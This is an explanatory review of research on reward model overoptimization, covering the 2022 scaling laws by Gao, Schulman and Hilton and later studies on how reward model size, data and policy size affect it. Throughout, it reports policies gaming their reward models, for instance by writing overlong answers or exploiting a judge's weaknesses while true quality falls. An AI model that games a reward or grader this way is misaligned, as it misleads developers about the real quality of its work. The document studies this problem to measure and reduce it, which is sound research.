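# How reward model size and policy size affect overoptimization: Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) and later tests

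## The experiment and the two curves it found

Developers can rarely measure the quality of a language model's answers directly, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to estimate it and then adjust the first model to score well on the estimate. This can lead to overoptimization, in which the answers improve at first but then get worse while the estimated score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in quality in a controlled experiment at OpenAI and fitted a short formula to the results for each of two optimization methods.

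### Training against a learned score

The experiment builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used RLHF to train models that summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to general instructions and produced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model that follows requests more reliably. The InstructGPT team first had about 40 contractors write example answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to each prompt, and the team trained a reward model on these comparisons. Finally, the team adjusted the fine-tuned model, called the policy at this stage, so that its responses earned higher scores from the reward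 model.

A reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, called a score, instead of a prediction of the next word. Training raises the score of the response the labeler chose and lowers the score of the other one, until the difference between them matches the log odds of the choice. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means a labeler would choose the higher-scoring response about 73 percent of the time. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change these odds, because they depend only on the difference.

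A reward model trained on human choices is bound to make mistakes. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted 72.4 percent of choices by the labelers who supplied their training data, and 69.6 percent of choices by other labelers. The labelers agreed with one another only 72.6 percent of the time.

Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, describes what happens next: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues illustrate it with answer length. If longer answers are usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model will score long answers highly in general, even those far longer than any in its training data, where extra length has stopped helping. OpenAI had already seen optimized policies write very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

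The experiment used two methods to optimize a policy against a reward model. In best-of-n, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This selection happens at inference time and doesn't change the policy's parameters. The second method was reinforcement learning (RL) with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses, scores them, and updates the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy.

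Gao, Schulman and Hilton measure how much a policy has been optimized by its KL distance (Kullback-Leibler divergence) from the initial policy. Each response that the optimized policy writes has a probability under that policy and a probability under the initial one. The KL distance is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, averaged over many responses and measured in nats. For example, if a developer kept only the best 1 percent of the initial policy's responses, each of those responses would become 100 times as probable, and the KL distance would be log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

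### A gold model in place of human judges

Researchers had often observed overoptimization before 2022 but had not measured it carefully, because the measurement needs a great many human judgments. Neighboring points on the curve differ only slightly in quality, and fitting a formula takes many points. For a single point on one curve, estimating the policy's win rate to within a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons.

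Gao and colleagues replaced human labelers with one fixed reward model, the gold reward model, and defined its scores as true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preference labels, then optimized policies against the proxies. Because scoring any response with the gold model costs almost nothing, they could track this measure of quality throughout optimization.

All the models came from the GPT-3 family, and the prompts came from InstructGPT. The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had built. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The team excluded two smaller ones that performed near chance and did not fit the trend. The initial policies, most with 1.2 billion parameters, had learned to imitate the human-written InstructGPT answers. The team generated 100,000 comparisons, each between two responses to the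 same prompt, and held out 10 percent to test the proxies.

In every comparison, the team labeled the response with the higher gold score as the better one, however narrow the margin. Human labelers are less consistent. The team also tried sampling labels at random, with probabilities based on the gold scores, but got noisier results. After the runs, they shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to unit variance, so a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

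For best-of-n, they could use one large pool of responses to estimate the gold score for every n up to the pool's size. OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains how. The method sorts the responses by proxy score and averages their gold scores, weighting each response by the number of subsets of size n in which it would have the highest proxy score. This average is an unbiased estimate of the expected gold score for best-of-n.

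In one published example, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a sentence about a pothole, and the gold score rose again to 0.55. Results on single prompts are erratic, and the formulas describe averages over many prompts. The gold model can also be wrong, since it scored the pothole above the sponge, but the experiment defines its scores as the truth.

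Under that definition, the setup captures the mismatch between the proxy and the source of its labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. The gold and proxy models also have a common origin, so they may well make some of the same errors, and shared errors do not show up as a loss. In the version published under the same title at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) added that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

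### The two curves

Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL distance. For small changes the KL distance behaves like a squared length: a change in the policy twice as large gives roughly four times the KL. The square root turns it back into something like an ordinary length. With R for the average gold score, the fitted law for best-of-n is

R = d(alpha − beta d)

and for reinforcement learning

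R = d(alpha − beta log d).

Alpha and beta are fitted to the data separately for each method. Alpha represents the gain, and beta represents the rate at which further optimization reduces it. Both change smoothly with the size of the proxy. R is set to zero at d = 0 by convention, since the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

For best-of-n no one has to measure the KL distance, because it follows from n:

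KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula can be derived using u, the fraction of the initial policy's responses that have a lower proxy score than a given response. Under the initial policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The largest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which is therefore also the ratio of new to old probability. The average of this ratio's logarithm is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the largest of n draws, log u averages −1/n, so the result is log n − (n − 1)/n. This comes to 0.64 nats for best-of-4, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10.0 for best-of-60,000.

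The derivation assumes that no two draws coincide. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the KL distance. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, for which the true distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to models with continuous outputs. For language models, the formula is nearly exact as long as every response has a probability far below 1/n². Paragraph-length answers easily meet this condition, but a one-word answer to a factual question may not. For such prompts, the experiment's horizontal axis somewhat overstates how far the policy has moved when n is large.

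The peak of each curve lies where its slope is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score R | d(alpha − beta d) | d(alpha − beta log d) |
| Slope | alpha − 2 beta d | alpha − beta − beta log d |
| Peak at d = | alpha/(2 beta) | exp(alpha/beta − 1) |
| Height of the peak | alpha²/(4 beta) | beta · exp(alpha/beta − 1) |
| Back at the starting score at d = | alpha/beta | exp(alpha/beta) |

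Setting the slope to zero shows that the best-of-n curve peaks at d = alpha/(2 beta), with a height of alpha²/(4 beta). The RL curve peaks where log d = alpha/beta − 1. At that point the bracket in the law reduces to beta, so the height is beta times d. A figure caption in both the 2022 and 2023 versions of the paper gives alpha/(2 beta) as the maximum best-of-n gold score, but that expression is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.

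In an invented example of the best-of-n law, alpha is 1 and beta is 0.2. The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, where the policy is 1.25 standard deviations better than the initial one. (The caption's formula would give a height of 2.5.) At d = 5 the whole gain is gone. Halving beta to 0.1 doubles both the peak's position, to d = 5, and its height, to 2.5. The number of samples needed to reach the peak grows far more, from about 1,400 responses per prompt at d = 2.5 (6.25 nats) to about 200 billion at d = 5 (25 nats). A better proxy can thus put the peak beyond the practical reach of best-of-n, and a developer using that method would then see only the rising part of the curve.

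The same two coefficients in the RL law would put the peak at a d of about 55, or a KL divergence of about 3,000 nats. Coefficients fitted for one method can't be used in the other method's formula.

### How well the formulas hold

The best evidence for the best-of-n law is that it correctly predicted later data. Gao and colleagues chose its form when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the new points followed the curve. This is a stricter test than fitting existing data, which a flexible formula can do by accident. However, the 60-fold increase in n raises d, the variable in the law, only from 2.4 to 3.2.

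The RL law did not pass a test of that kind. The team fitted it to the low-KL part of the runs and checked it against the rest, but they had chosen its form after seeing all the data. They also point out a flaw in the law. As d approaches zero, −log d grows without bound, so the curve has an infinite slope at the start. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the initial slope finite, but this version extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power law, d(alpha − beta d^gamma), which needs a third coefficient, but the best fits had a gamma close to zero, where the power law approaches the logarithmic form. The RL law is best read as a description of the middle and far part of the curve, with alpha as the gold score at d = 1 rather than the initial slope.

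Later theory gives a reason why the true curve cannot start vertically. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the gold rewards of possible responses as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation sigma. In their model, a policy at KL distance K gains at most K/t + t·sigma²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/sigma, where it equals sigma·√(2K), a straight line in d. So no optimization method can improve the gold score faster than in proportion to d, which is how the gain starts in the best-of-n law. The bound does not imply that the score must later fall, and the shape of the fall remains an empirical finding.

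The RL formula also fits results from outside RL. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. In place of the gold score, they used win rates judged by GPT-4. The RL formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL distance. These methods have no proxy score, so the fit suggests that the formula depends little on the details of PPO.

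Neither formula worked for the proxy scores. For best-of-n, the proxy score looks linear in d but bends slightly, and a linear fit did badly. Gao and colleagues also tried fits of the same form as the gold laws, but these gave systematically low predictions when extended to larger KL distances. They left the problem to future work. The lack of a proxy formula matters in practice because developers can normally see only the proxy score. The laws predict the gold score but give no reliable formula for the proxy-gold gap, the amount by which the proxy score overstates the gold score.

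### Why KL distance cannot compare the two methods

The RL curve rises and falls much more slowly with KL distance than the best-of-n curve does. Under the best-of-n formula, the score falls back to its starting value when d is twice its value at the peak, or four times the KL distance. Under the RL formula, d has to grow by a factor of e from the peak, and the KL distance by a factor of about 7.4. OpenAI reported that in its earlier work on tasks such as summarization, RL typically reached around 10 nats before true quality began to decline.

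RL covers more KL distance than best-of-n for the same effect, but that does not make it the gentler method. Best-of-n stays close to the initial policy because it can only choose among responses that policy generated, and its KL distance grows with the logarithm of n. In RL, each update starts from the policy produced by the last one, so the changes accumulate. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, an extra term that lowers the reward as the policy drifts, the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that distance comes from changes, such as in phrasing, that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score.

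Almost all of the change that best-of-n makes to the initial model's distribution helps raise the proxy score. The method multiplies the probability of a response by a factor that depends only on the response's rank under the proxy, so two responses of equal rank keep their relative odds. Gui and colleagues (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-N Sampling*, show that this gives essentially the best possible trade-off between KL distance and win rate against the initial model. Best-of-4 wins up to 80 percent of these comparisons, by the bound of Beirami and colleagues, at a KL distance of at most 0.64 nats. However, a win here means a higher rank under the same proxy that selected the response. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, stress that the method's real effectiveness depends critically on the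 quality of the proxy, and a proxy that ranks badly will lead best-of-n to favor the wrong responses.

Ten nats of RL and ten nats of best-of-n are therefore different amounts of optimization, and comparing gold scores at the same KL distance does not show which method is safer. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing the methods by proxy score instead, since both optimize for it. Plotted against proxy score, the two methods look much more alike, though not identical. RL has a larger proxy-gold gap early on, then reaches a higher peak gold score than best-of-n. KL distance remains a sound measure within a single method, and comparisons between large and small reward models have to be made that way.

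## Why larger reward models and more data help

Gao and colleagues varied the proxy reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters while holding the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. With larger proxies, gold scores were higher and began to decline at a greater KL distance. For best-of-n, alpha and beta both change smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For RL, the same alpha fits proxies of every size, while beta falls as the proxy grows.

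A small fall in beta changes an RL run a lot because the peak's position depends exponentially on alpha/beta. In an invented example with alpha fixed at 1, a beta of 0.5 puts the peak at 7.4 nats, with a gold score of 1.36. Lowering beta to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises its gold score to 1.79.

These trends are regular enough that a developer can estimate how high the gold score will peak for a given proxy size. However, they cannot continue indefinitely. If beta kept falling steadily with the logarithm of size, it would reach zero at some finite size, and the formulas have no peak when beta is zero.

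### Noise and unfamiliar responses

Gao and colleagues link alpha to random noise in the proxy's scores and beta to the proxy's errors on responses unlike its training data. They call these effects regressional and extremal Goodhart, terms from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects.

To see what noise does, suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, where both are normally distributed and average zero. A response with proxy score x then has an expected gold score of

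E[X | X + Z = x] = x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the variance of the noise is a third of the variance of the gold score, the fraction is 3/4. A response that the proxy rates 2 points above average then has an expected gold score only 1.5 points above average. The other half point comes from noise, since picking responses with high proxy scores favors those with positive noise.

This kind of noise reduces the gain but cannot lower quality, because the expected gold score still rises whenever the proxy score does. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the drop in quality mainly to extremal Goodhart. As optimization moves the policy away from the responses in the proxy's training data, patterns the proxy learned from them, such as a link between length and quality, stop holding. Under this explanation, beta falls with proxy size because larger proxies remain reliable over a wider range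 of responses.

The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, and alpha is the slope of the linear part of the gold curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton interpret the difference between the two slopes as a measure of how much of the optimization went into selecting noise. This interpretation works better for best-of-n than for RL. A less noisy proxy should give a higher alpha, yet one alpha fits RL runs against proxies that differ a thousandfold in size.

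Beta may also fall because the proxies and the gold model have a common origin. A proxy closer in size to the gold model may share more of its mistakes, which would lower beta even if the larger proxy were no closer to human opinion. The 2022 experiment cannot fully separate this effect from a gain in robustness. Doing so requires a standard of quality from outside the proxy's family, such as human judges, an unrelated model or problems with known answers.

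### Fresh comparisons and repeated ones

In a second set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons. They used a 12-million-parameter proxy for RL, and for best-of-n they tried every combination of proxy size and dataset size. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but alpha and beta changed less regularly with dataset size than with proxy size.

Proxy reward models of all sizes did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that threshold they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. But the larger ones did not need much less data than the smaller ones to start improving. Gao and colleagues note that this last result contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be a quirk of their setup.

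The threshold may exist because a proxy needs a minimum number of training steps. To test this, the team trained some proxies for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons and others for one pass over 8,000 different comparisons, so both groups took the same number of steps. The team measured validation loss, which is higher when a proxy gives low probability to the correct choice in held-out comparisons. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693.

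| Training data | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

The extra passes over the old comparisons lowered the loss by 0.002 and left the gold score unchanged, while the new comparisons lowered the loss by 0.031 and the gold score rose substantially. The proxies lacked information about preferences that more training on the old comparisons could not supply.

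Fresh data may help even more if it comes from the policy as it changes. Developers often pause RL, collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, and train a new reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues worked out what their RL formula implies for this practice. If a run covers a distance d in k equal stages, and each stage follows the formula from its own starting point, the total gold score is

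R = d(alpha − beta log d + beta log k).

The gain over a single stage is beta · d · log k. This gain grows with beta, so retraining offsets the errors on unfamiliar responses but not any loss that alpha captures. The calculation assumes that alpha and beta stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. The team tested neither assumption.

### A ceiling on the gain from data

Aouad and colleagues proposed a law for the effect of data in September 2026. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, so the proxy and gold models no longer came from the same family. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold gain at any n.

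This peak gain closely follows a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants, so returns to data diminish very quickly. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, this formula explains 99.2 percent of the variation among ten datasets of different sizes, compared with 80.3 percent for a fit to √M and 57.1 percent for a fit to M itself.

The square root is much less certain than the logarithm. A fit to plain log M explains 99.0 percent of the same variation, and when the team made the labels noisy, plain log M fitted this proxy slightly better (95.4 against 95.1 percent). The square root fitted the two larger proxies better when labels were noise-free. If the two curves are matched at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they never differ in between by more than about 4 percent of the total rise. The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons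 on each, so the law does not separate the value of more comparisons from the value of more varied prompts.

The square root comes from a theoretical bound. As in their limit on the gain at a given KL distance, gold rewards are normal draws with standard deviation sigma. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the possible responses suitable. The argument has three steps:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Nothing is known about the rest, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average.
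2. For a given prompt, about 2pM of the compared responses are suitable at most. No policy can do better than always choosing the best of these.
3. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most about sigma · √(2 log N).

The KL limit also applies, with K for the KL distance, so the gain is at most

sigma · √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

If pM is 10,000, the data limit the gain to 4.5 standard deviations. With a hundred times as much data, the limit rises only to 5.4. Under the formula, further optimization cannot raise this limit once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats of optimization.

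Like the KL limit, this bound does not explain why quality declines. It levels off once the data can support no further improvement, but it does not fall. The proof by Aouad and colleagues uses an ideal proxy that assigns each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimizing harder against that proxy never lowers the expected gold score, so the decline must come from the ways trained reward models differ from it. Reward model size could affect those differences, but the bound has no term for size because it holds for any method of learning from the comparisons.

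### Larger reward models in recent systems

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) compared reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters for use in an actual training pipeline. They trained the reward models on preference data that included human ratings, then used each one to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. Their main test was Arena-Hard, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to 500 difficult user prompts. GPT-4 Turbo is not from the same family as the reward models, so a resemblance between the judge and the reward models is less likely to explain the results.

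The 72-billion-parameter reward model produced the best policy once the scoring corrected for style. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy earned higher rewards by writing longer answers, and its Arena-Hard score depended heavily on whether the correction was on. Gao and colleagues had used this failure to illustrate extremal Goodhart. The largest reward model largely avoided it, and answer length stayed much more stable. The policy trained with that model also scored about 3 percent higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, although the training prompts contained no mathematics. On programming tests, the choice of reward model changed scores by less than 1 percent.

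Training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model was also unstable. With only a KL penalty, the best result came at step 350, before the run collapsed. After the team changed how the loss averages over tokens and squeezed the rewards into the range from −1 to 1, the best result came at step 950. With the largest reward model, a different 8-billion-parameter policy trained stably without any of these measures and scored slightly higher than with them (91.0 against 90.0 on Arena-Hard). The NVIDIA team did not plot quality against KL distance, so their results support the claim about size but do not test the formulas.

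Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied another kind of reward model, which reads two responses and writes a verdict on which is better. The task was writing short stories. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on stories that Reddit users had voted on. It labeled about 21,800 pairs of stories, and the team used these labels to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave only an answer, and others reasoned in writing first.

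The team then used each judge to train a 4-billion-parameter policy. The policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge chose one, and an update made the policy more likely to write stories like the chosen one. Every ten steps, the team saved a sample of the policy's stories. The gold model compared these samples to give each version of the policy an Elo rating, as used in chess. A version rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64 percent of their comparisons.

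| Judge | Peak gold rating, answer-only judge | Peak gold rating, reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1549 | 1507 |
| 14 billion parameters | 1719 | 1451 |

Among answer-only judges, the largest produced the best policy by a clear margin, even though that judge was more than three times the size of the policy. Reasoning judges also improved with size overall, but the 8-billion-parameter one slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one. Its lead was 56 points, equivalent to winning about 58 percent of comparisons. The team trained each combination only once, so this gap could be chance. The judges' resemblance to the gold model is also a concern again, because they all come from the Qwen3 family and the gold model gives answers without reasoning.

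Larger reward models may also stop helping when there is too little data. In *SoliReward* (2025), reward models for generated video improved clearly from 1 to 8 billion parameters but only a little from 8 to 14 billion. On unfamiliar videos, the largest model separated good from bad by a smaller margin than the middle-sized one, possibly because it had overfitted its training data. For image generation, *RewardDance* (2025) reports that rewards stayed more varied during RL when the reward model was larger. The paper interprets this as a sign that larger reward models were harder to exploit, but varied rewards are only indirect evidence.

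### Whether accuracy explains the benefit

Reward models that are larger or trained on more data are usually more accurate on held-out comparisons, and this could be the whole reason they resist overoptimization. Gao and colleagues proposed that two proxy reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, regardless of their size and amount of training data. They compared validation loss with the gold score at best-of-1,000 and found what they call weak evidence for the idea. If it were true, a developer could choose between reward models by their validation loss, without running the optimization.

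Raychev and colleagues found that a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. They trained a separate policy with each of several saved versions of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The version from step 250 agreed with the gold model on 79.2 percent of held-out pairs, and the version from step 300 agreed on 82.3 percent, but the earlier version produced the better policy. Reasoning judges were also more accurate than answer-only judges at every size, yet policies trained with answer-only judges peaked higher in seven of eight matched settings. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's rating by that judge rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

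Held-out accuracy can mislead in this way because it counts every error equally, but a wrong verdict's effect on the policy depends on the pair of responses being compared. Two judges with the same error rate can teach a policy different behavior if their errors fall on different pairs. The pairs also change during training. The held-out test used stories written by people, but during optimization the judge compared stories written by a policy that was being trained to get favorable verdicts from it.

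In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how closely a proxy reward model's accuracy tracks the quality of the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models of the same size, flipping a different share of the training labels for each, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

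They also calculated what to expect if noise were the only problem. With normally distributed scores, a proxy that ranks a fraction a of pairs correctly delivers cos²(π(1 − a)) of its apparent gain. The proxy in the earlier example, whose noise had a third of the variance of the gold score, would rank five pairs in six correctly and deliver three quarters of its apparent gain. Results for some of the actual proxies differed greatly from this prediction. At similar levels of accuracy, the gold score barely declined under best-of-n with one gold model but fell for nearly every proxy with another. Errors other than independent noise must have caused the difference, as Gao and colleagues had argued for beta.

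Accuracy is more informative when the test's responses are well chosen. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 publicly available reward models on mathematics problems, using correct answers in place of a gold model. They fitted the best-of-n formula to both the proxy score and the true score, then divided the area between the two curves by the area under the true-score curve. A result of zero means the two scores rise together.

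In one common test, a reward model must score a human-written solution above a wrong one from an early version of GPT-4. Accuracy on this test explained only 3 percent of the variation in overoptimization among the 14 reward models. The human solutions were much shorter than GPT-4's, so a reward model could often distinguish them by length. Kim and colleagues instead used three correct and three wrong solutions from a variety of language models, and required each correct one to outscore all the wrong ones. Accuracy on this version explained 94 percent of the variation.

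Wen and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy best predicts PPO results when the test compares very good responses with middling ones, while best-of-n results depend more on telling middling responses from poor ones. They suggest that PPO changes the policy more, so the proxy more often scores good responses. NVIDIA's small reward models fit this account. On RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.0 and the 72-billion-parameter model 95.2, a small gap given how differently their policies behaved.

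## Why policy size seemed to matter little

A larger reward model reduces overoptimization, but a larger policy might increase it by finding the reward model's mistakes sooner. Gao and colleagues tested this with policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They optimized both against a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model, using best-of-n and RL. They then repeated the RL comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy and saw similar results.

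The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the smaller policy and improved less before peaking, most visibly under best-of-n. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, and in the RL runs the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same.

Gao and colleagues tested only two policies, one with five times as many parameters as the other. Their proxy reward models differed in size by a factor of a thousand, so on a logarithmic scale the policy comparison covers less than a quarter of that range. They acknowledge that a study with more policy sizes might find trends they missed.

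### Quality, gain and overoptimization

The amount of overoptimization stayed nearly constant across policy sizes, whether measured by the KL distance at which the gold score peaked or by the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Policy size did affect other results. The larger policy performed better overall, and size also changed how much the policy gained from optimization.

A policy can gain less and still peak at the same distance, because the peak's position in the fitted formulas depends only on the ratio of alpha to beta. The larger policy must therefore have an alpha and a beta that are lower by the same proportion. In the earlier best-of-n example, with an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.2, the maximum gain was 1.25. If a larger policy had an alpha of 0.8 and a beta of 0.16, its gain would peak at the same distance but reach only 1. If the larger policy started half a point ahead, its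 peak score would still be higher.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found the same decline in gains among much larger policies. They used a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model to train policies with 9 to 200 billion parameters. The average improvement on tests of mathematics, programming and science fell from 4.4 percent for the smallest policy to 1.9 percent for the largest. With a 200-billion-parameter reward model, gains also shrank as policy size increased.

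These tests have correct answers, so the result does not depend on a gold model. But Hou and colleagues compared the policies' gains from training, not the KL distance at which quality peaked, so their result does not show whether larger policies overoptimize more. The gains may have shrunk because strong policies had less left to learn, or because the reward model did not score further improvements higher. Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate rewards are at least part of the cause.

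### Why an earlier peak seemed likely

Gao and colleagues expected the larger policy to peak at a substantially smaller KL distance. Shrinking the proxy reward model had moved the peak in that direction, and enlarging the policy also makes the proxy smaller relative to the policy. They also thought a larger policy might make better use of the same number of RL steps.

After the same number of steps, the 6-billion-parameter policy was at a lower KL distance than the smaller one. Since both peaked at almost the same KL distance, the larger policy must have taken more steps to reach its peak. This matters when comparing these results with later experiments, several of which track quality by training step.

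### The initial policy as a prior

Gao and colleagues offer a tentative explanation based on *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022). Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which gives each possibility a probability before the evidence comes in. It then multiplies each probability by a factor that reflects how well that possibility fits the evidence. RL with a KL penalty adjusts the probabilities of a language model's responses in a similar way.

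Let p0 be the initial policy, p the policy in training, r(y) the reward for response y, and lambda the weight of the penalty. Training tries to maximize

E[r(y)] − lambda · KL(p, p0),

where the average is over responses from p. The best possible policy, q, is

q(y) = p0(y) · exp(r(y)/lambda) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

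lambda · log Z − lambda · KL(p, q).

The first term does not depend on p. The second is largest when the KL distance between p and q is zero, which happens only when they are the same policy.

For example, suppose the initial policy writes response A 90 percent of the time and response B 10 percent of the time. If B earns 2 points more than A and lambda is 1, the odds of B rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, so the best policy writes B about 45 percent of the time. This works like a Bayesian update, with the initial policy as the prior and the rewards as the evidence.

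On this view, a larger policy is a better prior because it imitates the human-written answers more accurately. But the evidence still comes from the same proxy, and it changes the odds between two responses by the same factor for a large policy as for a small one. This would explain how the larger policy could start with a higher gold score without exploiting the proxy more than the smaller one does.

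Korbak and colleagues' result concerns RL with a KL penalty, but the policy-size runs had no such penalty. Gao and colleagues argue that the result still applies because, in separate runs with different penalties, the gold score depended only on the KL distance the policy had reached, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings.

The Bayesian account remains a hypothesis. It describes the best possible policy, which a trained network only approximates. A larger network might approximate it more closely with the same training, so size could matter in a way the account leaves out. The formula also does not imply that two different priors must peak at the same KL distance.

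### Larger policies against a fixed grader

Later studies found effects in different directions. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews how various risks change with model size. It lists the 2022 result as flat or mixed, alongside one study in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more and another in which larger models overoptimized less. These studies varied different things, and few measured quality against KL distance.

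In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a design close to the 2022 one. They trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and GPT-4o-mini marked which criteria the answer met. The team kept this grader fixed and checked its marks with a panel of three stronger models.

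Every 25 training steps, the team calculated the weighted share of GPT-4o-mini's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. This share began near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points for all three policies. The larger policies also earned higher scores from the panel. As in the 2022 study, size improved quality without clearly changing how much the policy exploited its grader, although the two studies measured exploitation differently.

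The timing of the peaks showed no clear trend with policy size. The panel's score was highest at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter one and step 400 for the largest, whose run ended there. These timings are rough, because the team trained each size only once and scores changed little near the end.

Raychev and colleagues found an earlier peak for larger policies, but only with one kind of judge. In their story-writing experiments, they kept the judge at 4 billion parameters and trained policies of four sizes for about 460 steps. The last column of the table shows how much higher the gold rating peaked with an answer-only judge than with a reasoning judge.

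| Policy size | Gold peak with the reasoning judge | Advantage of the answer-only judge, in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | near the end | −35 |
| 1.7 billion | near the end | 113 |
| 4 billion | about step 320 | 135 |
| 8 billion | about step 130 | 302 |

With the reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak of the four policies but began to decline much sooner. With the answer-only judge, larger policies did better. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450 with a gold rating of 1736, compared with 1488 for the 4-billion-parameter policy. That lead corresponds to winning about 81 percent of comparisons.

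The choice of judge also mattered more for larger policies. It made little difference to the smallest policy, but the largest one's peak score was 302 points lower when it trained with the reasoning judge. Raychev and colleagues think larger policies may have found that judge's weaknesses sooner, but say their data do not identify the cause.

The result does not directly refute the 2022 finding, because it compares policies by training step rather than by KL distance. The 8-billion-parameter policy could have reached the same KL distance by step 130 as the 4-billion-parameter one had by step 320. Raychev and colleagues have KL values for these runs, but they no longer have a full record of how the values were processed and advise against treating them as precise.

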